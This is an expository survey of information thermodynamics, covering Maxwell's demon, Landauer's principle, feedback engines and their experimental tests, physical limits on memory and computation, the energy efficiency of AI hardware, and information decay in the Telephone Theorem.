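For decades, many physicists tried to resolve the paradox by showing that measurement requires work, for example to produce the light needed to see the molecule. But in 1982 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that measuring can in principle take no work. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, credit him with resolving the paradox by showing that the work is required in step 5 instead. He relied on the principle that his colleague Rolf Landauer had published in 1961.

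Landauer's principle concerns operations whose input we can't work out from their output, such as resetting a bit, which turns both 0 and 1 into 0. If the two values are equally likely beforehand, the memory has a thermodynamic entropy of k ln 2 before the reset and none afterwards. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Supplying this energy uses up all the work the engine gained.

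The measurement gives the memory a random value, but that value matches the molecule's position, so the total entropy stays the same. During the expansion, the walls give up heat and lose one bit of entropy. The record no longer matches anything in the box, so the memory's one bit of entropy offsets the walls' loss. Resetting the memory then moves that bit into the walls. A demon with a million blank bits could run the engine a million times before it had to erase anything, using up one blank bit each time.

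Landauer's figure assumes that the memory's two states contain the same number of microscopic arrangements. Suppose state 0 is larger, with four times as many arrangements as state 1. Resetting a random bit then need not release any heat, because confining the memory to state 0 doesn't reduce its thermodynamic entropy. But recording a result now takes at least kT ln 2 of work, because half the time the memory has to move from the larger state into the smaller one. Measuring and erasing together therefore still take at least kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment on such a memory, a glass bead in two unequal wells.

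### The second law with feedback

Most engines are not as tidy as Szilard's, and most measurements contain errors. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda extended the second law to these cases in 2008:

extracted work ≤ drop in free energy + kT × I.

Here I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement result, in nats. Free energy is a system's average energy minus T times its thermodynamic entropy. Without measurement, the second law limits the work an agent can extract at a fixed temperature to the drop in free energy.

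The proof follows the same steps as the proof of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, using the ordinary second law as the limit for each measurement result. The extra term appears because a measurement lowers the average uncertainty about the system by I, which raises the system's average free energy given the results by kT × I.

Suppose the agent in Szilard's engine uses the sensor from the weather example, which is wrong 10% of the time. The sensor provides 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, so the agent can extract at most 0.368 kT per cycle on average. The agent reaches this limit by stopping the partition when the side the sensor indicated fills 90% of the box. This yields kT ln 1.8, or 0.588 kT, when the sensor is right and requires kT ln 5, or 1.609 kT, when it is wrong, for an average yield of 0.368 kT. If the agent let the partition travel the whole way, a wrong reading would put the molecule on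 the shrinking side, and squeezing it into zero volume would take unlimited work.

*Information Thermodynamics* (2011), a review by Sagawa and Ueda, calls a device like this an "information heat engine". Its energy comes from random thermal motion in the surroundings, which the information makes usable. The inequality covers only the system the agent acts on, not the energy used to record and erase the results.

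### Two working demons

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built the first Szilard-type demon. They pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface at a single point, so that the pair could only rotate. Collisions with the water around it turned the pair at random. Electric fields gave it an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with barriers of about 3 kT and a rise of about 1.1 kT per full turn. Left alone, the pair jumped between steps in both directions but drifted down on average.

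Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and a computer checked the particle's angle. If random motion had carried it into a certain region, the computer shifted the landscape so that the particle settled into the next step up. Otherwise, the computer did nothing. The particle climbed even though the shift took energy out of it instead of pushing it.

The particle was in the right region in 5.9% of cycles, so each check supplied 0.22 nats on average. Toyabe and colleagues measured a free energy gain of 0.062 kT per cycle beyond the work they had done on the particle, which is 28% of what the inequality allows. The delay between observing and shifting was 1.1 milliseconds for this result. With long delays, the particle had already left the region when the landscape moved, and it went down the stairs again.

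Toyabe and colleagues also tested a stricter law. Under the Jarzynski equality, the average of exp((ΔF − W)/kT) is exactly 1 when there is no feedback, where ΔF is the gain in free energy and W is the work done on the particle. With feedback, the average should equal γ, a measure of how reliably the motion retraces its path when the experimenter runs the same operations backwards. They measured γ separately and found that it matched the average over a wide range of delays.

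The second law holds because the demon in this experiment includes a camera and a computer. A computer that draws 100 watts uses about 10^22 times as much energy in one cycle as the particle gained.

In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014), Koski and colleagues replaced the molecule with an electric charge. Their box consists of two tiny metal islands joined by a junction that electrons can tunnel through. Each island contains many electrons, and the box's two states differ in which island holds one extra electron. The other electrons serve as the heat bath. A sensitive electrometer detects which island the extra electron is on.

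At the start, the electron is equally likely to be on either island. Once the electrometer has located it, a fast voltage change lowers the energy of that island by some large amount E, which traps the electron and yields work E. Slowly returning the voltage to its original value takes only about E − kT ln 2 of work, because near the end the electron absorbs heat from the bath as it hops between the islands. In the ideal case, the engine therefore gains kT ln 2 of work per cycle, as Szilard's does. *Thermodynamics in Single-Electron Circuits and Superconducting Qubits* (2018) reports that in the first single-electron demons, a thermodynamic relation that includes mutual information held to within the experimental accuracy of 8%. *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026) extends such tests to quantum systems.

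### Measuring the heat from one erased bit

These engines show what an agent gains from a measurement. The first test of how much energy it needs to erase one appeared in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account. The memory was a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created two wells about one micrometre apart. The bead represented 0 in the left well and 1 in the right.

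With the laser at high power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT and moved the whole cell of water so that the flow dragged the bead to the left. They then stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever well the bead started in, and the bead started equally often in each.

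The average heat fell as the erasure became slower. Bérut and colleagues fitted their best runs with the formula A + B/τ, where τ is how long the drag acted. The fit gave A = 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure, close to the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. With A fixed at the predicted value, B was 8.15 kT seconds, so a ten-second erasure releases about 1.5 kT and a forty-second one about 0.9 kT. Landauer's principle limits only the average heat, and in some individual runs the heat was below the limit or even negative because a random kick carried the bead the right way.

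The agreement depends on some choices. The bead sometimes ended in the wrong well, and a less reliable erasure has a lower limit:

heat ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the proportion of successes. To approximate perfect erasure, Bérut and colleagues averaged only over the runs that succeeded. In their slowest run, with p about 80%, the limit is 0.19 kT. The average heat was 0.26 kT over all runs and 0.59 kT over the successful ones. They also measured only the heat from the drag, and used simulations to estimate that the rest was about a tenth of the limit.

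Jun and colleagues describe this as a test of partial erasure. Their experiment used a feedback system that tracked a bead and applied forces to imitate a double well, which allowed closer control of the wells' shape. According to *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020), the two experiments together show that the average heat levels off at Landauer's bound. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) lists later tests with nanomagnets, a single atom and superconducting circuits.

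An experiment with a different design supports the claim that the heat comes from erasing information, not from handling it in general. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes how experimenters moved charge slowly through a resistor. When the operation erased no known information, it released much less heat than kT ln 2.

### Does Landauer's principle assume the second law?

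The derivation of Landauer's principle above starts from the second law, as does the one by Bérut and colleagues. In the late 1990s the philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that this makes the usual answer to Maxwell's demon circular. If we assume that the demon and the gas together obey the second law, the demon fails by assumption, and Landauer's principle adds nothing. If we don't assume this, we need an independent reason to believe that erasing a bit must release heat, and Earman and Norton argued that nobody had given one.

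In a 2003 reply, Bennett accepted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defended it as an explanation of why the demon cannot violate that law. It corrects the belief that the unavoidable entropy increase must come from the measurement.

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* claims more, namely that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics. It is possible to derive the principle without mentioning the second law, as David Reeb and Michael Wolf did in 2014. We need two assumptions. The microscopic laws never turn two different states of memory and bath into the same state, and the bath starts in thermal equilibrium at temperature T, uncorrelated with the memory. The argument then runs as follows:

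1. Because the laws keep different states different, the joint entropy of memory and bath stays constant.
2. The entropies of two parts always add up to at least their joint entropy. If erasure lowers the memory's entropy by ln 2 nats, the bath's must rise by at least ln 2.
3. Thermal equilibrium has the lowest free energy possible at a given temperature. The bath therefore can't gain ln 2 nats of entropy without absorbing at least kT ln 2 of energy.

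This answers part of the charge, but the proof relies on the assumption that the bath starts out uncorrelated with the memory for much of what earlier arguments took from the second law. If the surroundings contain a second copy of the bit, for example, an agent can use the copy to reset the first one without releasing any heat. So a sceptic can still ask why real baths start out uncorrelated with the memories they cool. Still, the proof reduces a dispute about intelligent beings to a question about initial conditions, which applies equally to a demon and a lump of iron.

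Norton has also argued that a real Szilard engine would fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Moving a partition reliably on the scale of a single molecule means overcoming the partition's random thermal motion, and that takes more than kT ln 2 of energy at every step. The experiments don't refute this, because they measure the heat and work of one bead or one electron and leave out the lasers, voltage sources and computers that carry out the steps.

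### Why measuring needs a blank memory

Bennett's free measurement has a condition, which Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain in an appendix. Let m be the state of a memory and e the state of its environment. We might want a measurement to replace whatever is in the memory with a copy of the environment:

(m, e) → (e, e).

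With one bit each, this turns four possible states into two, since 00 and 10 both become 00. The operation is therefore irreversible, and nothing can carry it out without moving entropy somewhere else. If the memory is known to be 0 at the start, the operation becomes

(0, e) → (e, e),

which turns two states into two and so can be reversible.

Flipping the memory bit if the environment is 1, and leaving it alone if the environment is 0, is a reversible operation that works for every m. If the memory starts at 0, it ends up as a copy of the environment. But if it starts in an unknown random state, it is still random afterwards whatever the environment was, so it carries no information about the environment. An agent that has run out of blank memory therefore has to do work to erase some before it can learn anything new.

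The memory can serve as fuel as long as its contents are predictable, even if they aren't all zeros. Bennett pointed out that the first trillion digits of π would work, because a short program can turn them back into zeros. A memory filled with digits that no short program can produce is useless as fuel, even if someone prepared it deliberately. An agent could copy those digits and use the copy to clear the original, but its own memory would then hold the same digits.

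Ebtekar and colleagues then consider an observer that has no blank memory. It knows nothing about the universe, so it gives equal probability to every joint state of its memory and its environment. They generously let it choose the laws of physics, provided that entropy can't decrease. The observer might seem able to choose laws that copy the environment into its memory or make the environment match its beliefs.

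The observer's beliefs already have the maximum possible entropy, so they can't change under any law it may choose. It always assigns equal probability to every joint state of its memory and the environment, so the two never have any mutual information. The observer can't even become confident that it has set its own memory to zero.

Suppose the observer instead starts with one gigabyte of memory in a known state and knows nothing about anything else. It can now make measurements, but its beliefs can never be more than one gigabyte away from maximum entropy. One gigabyte is less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin in physical units. At room temperature, that corresponds to enough work to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about two thousandths of a millimetre. This observer could never be sure of finding enough order to drive an engine of ordinary size, however much order the universe contains.

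This conclusion concerns the observer's starting beliefs as well as physics. Scientists draw large conclusions from little data because they expect patterns to continue. An observer who gives every state equal probability cannot expect this. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore argue that an observer must favour some hypotheses from the start, and they choose those with short descriptions relative to what the observer already has.

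David Wolpert, Carlo Rovelli and Jordan Scharnhorst have proposed a different remedy, which is to start from what we know about the universe at two times, the Big Bang and the present. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that nobody can directly observe the state of the universe at either time. On both views, an agent can't get its first knowledge of the world from measurement alone, because a measurement gives knowledge only if the agent already has some order or expectation to build on.

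### Memory that does not predict

Because blank memory is limited, an agent should be careful about what it records. Susanne Still, David Sivak, Anthony Bell and Gavin Crooks gave an exact version of this advice in *Thermodynamics of Prediction* (2012). They considered a memory with state s that responds to a changing signal x. Each time the signal changes, it does work on the memory, and the memory then adjusts and exchanges heat with its surroundings. They proved that when the signal changes from x_t to x_(t+1), the wasted work is on average

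kT × [I(s_t; x_t) − I(s_t; x_(t+1))],

with information in nats. The first term is what the memory carries about the present signal and the second is what it carries about the next one, so the memory wastes work in proportion to the information that has no predictive value.

This is because the signal changes while the memory stays the same. Wasted work is work that doesn't raise the memory's free energy. That free energy depends on how uncertain the memory's state is given the signal. When the signal changes, this uncertainty rises by exactly the mutual information lost.

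Suppose the memory matches today's weather perfectly, and each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 90%. The memory then carries one bit about today and 0.531 bits about tomorrow. The remaining 0.469 bits waste 0.325 kT each day. This waste would rise to the full kT ln 2 if each day's weather were independent of the last, and fall to zero if the weather never changed.

Still and colleagues concluded that a system that keeps information about its environment and runs at maximum energy efficiency must be predictive. This applies equally to molecular machines and brains. But in their model, the memory does not affect the signal, whereas an agent's actions influence what it observes next.

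### Agents that act as well as sense

Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, include the effect of actions. In their model, the environment passes the agent a small physical system in each round. The system's state encodes a percept, meaning what the agent observes. The agent changes it into a state that encodes an action and passes it back. Turning a predictable state into a random one yields work, just as Szilard's molecule yields work when it expands. In units of kT ln 2, an agent can extract on average at most

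H(A|M) − H(S|M)

per round, where A is the action, S is the percept and M is the agent's memory.

The work capacity of an environment is the highest average work that any agent could extract in it. It lies between zero and log₂ of the number of possible percepts. In the special case of Szilard's box, the capacity is zero if the environment supplies no measurement result. If it does supply one, the capacity is the most mutual information that the result can carry about the molecule's position, and the environment supplies any work needed to produce the record.

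When actions don't affect later percepts, the agent is in effect processing a tape that has already been written. Suppose a 1 on the tape is always followed by a 0, while a 0 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two-thirds of the symbols are then 0, so an agent that remembers the previous symbol has an average uncertainty of 2/3 of a bit about the next one. If it replaces each symbol with a completely random one, it gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of a unit of work per round. An agent without memory gains only 0.082 of a unit.

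This agent predicts its percepts as well as it can, and it makes its actions completely random without keeping a record of them. Fiderer and colleagues prove that on a tape, the most efficient agents with a given amount of memory are exactly the ones that follow these two design rules.

They also prove that both rules can fail when actions have effects. In their example, action 0 always leads to percept 0, while action 1 leads to percept 0 or 1 with equal probability. Here are three possible agents, with uncertainties in bits and work in units of kT ln 2:

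| Agent | Uncertainty about action | Uncertainty about percept | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 0 or 1 equally often, remembers its choice | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Picks 0 or 1 equally often, keeps no record | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Picks 0 about 71% of the time, keeps no record | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |

An agent in this environment has to remember its actions to predict its percepts as well as possible. But an action that the agent remembers isn't random given its memory, so it yields no work. The best a fully predictive agent can do is break even by always choosing 0. Completely random actions also fall short, because choosing 0 more often makes the percepts easier to predict. The third agent achieves the environment's full work capacity by balancing the randomness of its actions against the predictability of its percepts.

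In a second example, Fiderer and colleagues gradually increased how much an agent's actions influenced the tape described above. When actions had no influence on the tape or controlled it completely, fully predictive agents could still be the most efficient. At intermediate levels of influence, the best agents they found by numerical search remembered some useful facts and forgot others. Agents with three or four memory states did no better than those with two.

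These results show that prediction can waste energy, but not that it usually does. The model also assumes ideal conditions, with slow operations and control equipment that uses no energy, and the agent's only goal is to extract work. An animal that needs to avoid predators may have good reason to remember its actions even if doing so uses some energy.

### Why the last bit of heat is so expensive

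The second law with feedback can also greatly underestimate how much information an engine needs. Leighton and colleagues apply their general bound on control to an engine in which a laser trap holds a tiny bead in water. When the bead happens to move up, the controller raises the trap, so the bead gradually climbs against gravity. On average the controller does no work on the bead, and all the energy comes from the heat of the water.

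Let q be the heat extracted, in units of kT, and i the information used, in nats, both per relaxation time (the time the bead takes to settle in the trap, here 0.8 milliseconds). The second law with feedback requires only q ≤ i. Leighton and colleagues derive the tighter bound

q + (q/δ)² ≤ i/(1 + i),

where δ measures the bead's weight and is 0.8 in this case. The right-hand side never quite reaches 1, so q can never quite reach 0.54. The closer it gets, the more information the controller needs:

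| Share of maximum heat | Minimum information, second law with feedback | Minimum information, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 0.54 | 68 |

To extract heat at the maximum rate, the controller would have to keep the bead at one exact distance from the trap's centre. The water keeps knocking the bead away from that distance, so by the earlier formula, D/σ², the controller would need information at an unlimited rate.

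In simulations of the controller from the original experiment, the information required did grow without limit as the engine approached its maximum. That controller could move the trap only to the mirror-image position on the other side of the bead, which kept its output well below the bound. A controller that applies the water's random motion in reverse, like the best controller for the noisy bit, came close to the bound. To do so, it has to exchange energy with the bead in individual steps, although these exchanges average to zero.

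## How large are the physical limits on memory, speed and energy?

Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat an agent releases for each bit it erases. The limits on how many bits it can hold and how fast it can change them depend instead on its energy, its size and the speed of light. These two limits apply to all matter, whether or not it computes anything.

### How much information fits in a region

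The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with total energy E inside a sphere of radius R has a thermodynamic entropy of at most 2πkRE/ħc. Here c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Dividing by k ln 2 gives the limit in bits:

information ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2).

According to *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, a thought experiment motivated the bound. Someone drops an object into a black hole in a way that adds as little energy to the black hole as possible. The object's entropy disappears with it, while the black hole's entropy grows only with the energy it gains. If the object's entropy could exceed the bound, the total entropy could fall.

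E includes the energy of the object's mass, mc². For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. A human brain is slightly heavier and larger, so its limit is slightly higher. Adding mass to the sphere would raise the limit until the sphere became a black hole, at about seven times the mass of the Earth. It would then hold about 7 × 10^67 bits.

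Whether the bound is true depends on how one defines its terms. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) treats it as a conjecture and describes counterexamples. In one, an electromagnetic field between parallel metal plates can exceed the bound by any factor, given enough plates, but this counts only the field's energy, not the plates'.

Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, describe a precise version of the Bekenstein bound that Horacio Casini proved within quantum field theory. It concerns how well someone confined to a region can distinguish the matter there from empty space. They then test whether the bound limits communication when the sender has access to all of space and the receiver to only part of it. The limit holds for ordinary bits and quantum bits (qubits) but fails for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource that lets a receiver test whether a message matches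 a chosen state. It holds for zero-bits too if the sender's energy and space are also restricted.

### How fast a state can change

In quantum mechanics, a measurement can distinguish two states with certainty only if they are orthogonal, which means that their overlap is zero. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that an isolated system needs at least

t ≥ h/4E

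to reach a state orthogonal to its present one, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels E_n with weights p_n that add up to 1. Its overlap with itself after a time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n exp(−iE_n t/ħ).

For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each level and adding up gives

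Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts. When the states are orthogonal, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

A system that alternates between two states can reach this limit. One that passes through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, at 2E/h states per second, or about 3 × 10^33 per second for each joule. The system must have this energy but doesn't have to use it up.

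The speed of light also limits how fast an agent can gather information and coordinate its parts. News from a distance d takes at least d/c to arrive, so anything an agent sees on the Sun happened about eight minutes ago. A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross an agent of radius R, so opposite sides of an agent the size of the Earth would be at least 0.04 seconds out of touch. *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* (2026) divides Bekenstein's limit by this crossing time, which gives a maximum information rate of

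πE/(ħ ln 2),

or about 4 × 10^34 bits per second for each joule. The radius cancels out, because a larger system can hold more information but takes longer to send it across.

### One kilogram in one litre

*Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by Seth Lloyd, describes a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that uses all its energy, E = mc² = 9.0 × 10^16 joules, for computing. If each operation takes the minimum time h/4E, the computer can perform 4E/h = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total rate, because each processor becomes proportionally slower. Operations that pass through more than two states would run at half this rate.

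To estimate the memory, Lloyd imagines that all the mass has turned into light. The light fills the litre at a temperature T of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, and its thermodynamic entropy is 4E/3T. Dividing this entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits, about 10^11 times less than Bekenstein's bound allows. A one-kilogram black hole reaches the bound exactly, but it is so small that it holds only 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

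A bit in Lloyd's computer could flip about 10^10 times in the time light takes to cross the computer. The parts would therefore have to do most of their computing without exchanging signals.

Lloyd calculates that such a machine could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations, and that removing even these errors would require it to radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each nucleus would hold about 10^25 bits and could perform about 10^40 operations per second, but reading only 10^23 of those bits in sequence, at a trillion bits per second, would take over 3,000 years.

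These limits also restrict learning by brute force. Lloyd estimated that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations, or about 2^399. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) concludes that a learner with no prior information has no guarantee of discovering a rule whose shortest description is longer than about 400 bits, because there are too many programs of that length to try them all. A learner that already knows something about the rule can try fewer programs.

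A litre of water has the same mass and volume as the one-kilogram computer, so it has the same limits on how much information it can hold and how fast its state can change. An agent must obey these limits too, but they don't explain how it differs from the water.

### Does energy limit the speed of computation?

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that each operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state, an assumption that the Margolus-Levitin theorem does not supply. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) say in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that one can treat such a change as the elementary step of a computation. This seems reasonable, since flipping a bit from 0 to 1 does produce an orthogonal state.

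Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, shows that a quantum computer can avoid the limit that energy places on computing speed. His design has a counter, and each time it advances by one, the computer performs the next operation. Because the counter is a quantum object, it can be spread over many positions at once, like a wave.

Suppose a program has 1,000 operations. Jordan adds about 1,000 steps that do nothing before the program and another 1,000 after it. The wave starts out spread over the steps before the program, travels through the program, and ends up spread over the steps after it. At the start no operation has happened, and at the end all of them have. But the wave has moved only about two of its own widths, so the computer has passed through only about three orthogonal states. (The wave also spreads as it travels. With 2,000 extra steps at each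 end, the program finishes with a probability of at least 88%.)

A longer program allows a wider wave, which has less energy. The number of operations per second for each joule therefore grows in proportion to the program's length, without limit. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the operations still happen in the right order because their timings are correlated.

Jordan's design needs ever stronger forces between its parts to get unlimited speed from a fixed amount of energy. If the forces have a fixed strength, longer programs need less and less energy but don't run faster. Jordan leaves open whether the design could withstand noise.

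Jordan recovers a speed limit by assuming that signals have a maximum speed and that qubits can't be packed beyond a certain density. If neighbouring qubits are 0.1 nanometres apart, an operation on two of them takes at least 3 × 10^−19 seconds, the time light needs to travel between them.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still uses the theorem to cap logical operations. Jordan's counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem, but it means that Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is a limit on changes between fully distinguishable states. The figure limits operations only for computers in which each operation makes such a change.

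### How far AI hardware is from Landauer's limit

Current hardware is nowhere near these limits on memory and speed. The energy limit is closer, though how close depends on what we count.

AMD rates its MI355X, an AI accelerator released in 2025, at a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a typical power of 1,400 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives 5.6 × 10^−13 joules per operation. At 300 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

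To compare the two, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates between N and N log N bits for an operation on N-bit numbers. For the 16-bit numbers here, that is 16 to 64 bits if the logarithm is base 2. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that ordinary processors may discard as much as one bit at every logic gate. The last row of the table assumes 1,000 gates per operation, purely for illustration.

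| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy (joules) | Actual energy divided by minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 200 million |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10^−20 | 12 million |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^−19 | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10^−18 | 200,000 |

These figures are for a chip running at its peak speed, and they include only the chip's own power. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* gives a total of 2.09 kilowatts per chip once supporting equipment is included. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), clusters of such chips reach only 45–55% of their theoretical speed. If power stayed the same at half speed, the two corrections together would triple every gap in the table.

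Using less precise numbers saves energy but doesn't necessarily bring the chip closer to the minimum. The chip performs four times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so each operation takes a quarter of the energy. But if each also erases a quarter as many bits, the energy used is still 12 million times the minimum.

The choice of unit matters even more. *Photons = Tokens* puts the gap at 10^3 to 10^6 for one switch of a logic gate, but at 10^19 to 10^20 for one token, a word or part of a word that a language model produces. A token takes around 10^12 operations, which would use 0.56 joules on the MI355X, about 2 × 10^20 times the minimum for erasing a single bit. Most of this ratio comes from comparing a trillion operations with one erasure.

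Much of the energy goes into moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^−13 joules and that reading one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 10^−15 to 10^−13 joules per operation for future accelerators. Even the lower end of that range is about 20,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase 16 bits.

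### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasure, and a computer does not have to erase anything to compute. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Three of the four input pairs give 0, so we can't always recover the inputs from the output. If the inputs are random, the gate loses 1.19 bits on average. A Toffoli gate has a third input, which it flips if the other two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. The gate also outputs those two unchanged, so no information is lost.

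In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations like this are enough for any computation. Saving every intermediate result would soon fill the memory, but the computer can copy its final answer into blank memory and then run the computation backwards, which returns its working memory to its original state. A computation done this way has no minimum heat in principle, but approaching zero heat means working very slowly, and removing random errors still takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

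*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* points out that when memory is limited, using extra space to make a computation reversible only delays the destruction of bits. This matters for an agent because it keeps receiving new observations. Suppose a robot's memory is full and its camera supplies a billion random bits per second. The robot has to discard bits at the same rate, which releases at least 3 × 10^−12 watts of heat, no matter how much or how cleverly it computes.

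The same applies when an agent updates its model of the world. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) shows that replacing a state Z_t with the next state Z_(t+1) discards at least H(Z_t|Z_(t+1)) bits, the uncertainty that remains about the old state given the new one. If a robot tracks which of eight equally likely positions on a circle it occupies and moves one place around, its new position reveals its old one, so the update need not erase anything. If it instead replaces its position with "left half" or "right half", it discards two bits.

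### Measuring intelligence per joule

Two proposals from 2026 use these energy limits to measure how efficiently an agent learns or acts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines two measures, one for learning and one for control.

The learning measure is the number of bits an agent learns about its environment, divided by the energy it uses. Suppose an agent is in one of eight equally likely mazes, and Z stands for which one. An agent that works out which maze it is in has learned three bits about Z. In general, the amount learned is

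I(W_after; Z | W_before),

where W_before and W_after are the agent's internal states before and after learning.

Takahashi and Hayashi derive a limit on this measure from two earlier results. Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert showed that, under certain assumptions, the information a learning system gains from its data can't exceed the total thermodynamic entropy it produces, divided by k ln 2. The data-processing inequality implies that the system can't learn more about Z than about the data. If the system's own entropy stays the same on average, each bit it learns releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so at 300 kelvin it can learn at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat.

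The limit disappears if someone gives the agent blank memory and doesn't count the energy needed to prepare it, as with Bennett's free measurement. Takahashi and Hayashi also prove this, and they require any comparison of an agent with Landauer's limit to include the preparation of its memory.

The control measure uses empowerment, the largest mutual information possible between an agent's actions and what it later observes. Like Wentworth's measure of control, empowerment grows with the number of outcomes the agent can reliably choose between. Dividing empowerment by the expected energy of the actions gives bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi call a limit near 1/(kT ln 2) plausible here too, but don't derive one.

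An agent's score on either measure depends on the choice of Z, measurement precision, time period and energy to count. When Z is unknown, Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how much better a model compresses data. In their example, a language model with a billion parameters needs 2.98 bits per token on a test, while one with 410 million needs 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. They estimate that training it took 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, which gives about 0.1 bits per joule. That figure depends on the number of tokens chosen, and with a trillion it would be about 100 bits per joule.

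Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that measures of this kind don't distinguish information that is useful to the agent. He counts only information that helps the agent predict or control what matters for its survival or its goal, and divides the gain by the work the agent dissipates. He acknowledges that physics doesn't determine what matters, so this too is a choice.

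His example has three agents that each learn from eight rounds of a simple task. In each round, one bit determines the right action and another is irrelevant. One agent stores only the relevant bit, one stores both in a lookup table, and one stores only the irrelevant bit. The last scores zero by definition. The agent that stores only the relevant bit scores 50% higher than the one with the lookup table, but that is because Djordjevic assumes it erases two bits per round and the lookup-table agent erases three. If the lookup-table agent erased only one, it would score twice as high as the agent that stores only the relevant bit.

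## Do agents preserve information that other subsystems lose?

An agent must also keep what it has learned, and records decay. Rain washes away footprints, and a rumour changes as people repeat it. But people can write things down, compare copies and correct mistakes, so agents can look exempt from the rule that processing never adds information about a source.

### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem*, an essay by Wentworth, compares every physical process that passes information through many stages to the game of telephone. In that game, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last player usually hears something quite different from the original. In the physical process, the original message M₀ affects a layer M₁, which affects a layer M₂, and so on. Each layer has to include everything through which earlier layers can affect later ones. For example, the inside of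 a closed box can affect the outside only through the walls, or through its contents at the moment someone opens it.

By the data-processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises from one layer to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it converges to a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing, so any information that survives in the long run must pass from layer to layer almost perfectly. For instance, if M₀ has one bit of entropy, the losses total at most one bit, so fewer than 100 steps can each lose more than 0.01 bits.

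Wentworth's next claim is that information passes between layers without loss only if a deterministic constraint carries it. This is a quantity that has the same value in both layers:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

In the game, information about the length of the message survives perfectly if every player passes on a message of exactly the same length.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves this for variables with finitely many values. Suppose M₁ and M₂ carry equal amounts of information about M₀. Someone who knows M₁ learns nothing more about M₀ from M₂, because M₀ affects M₂ only through M₁. Since the amounts are equal, someone who knows M₂ learns nothing more about M₀ from M₁ either. The probabilities of M₀'s possible values are therefore the same given M₁, M₂ or both. These probabilities are the quantity the two layers share.

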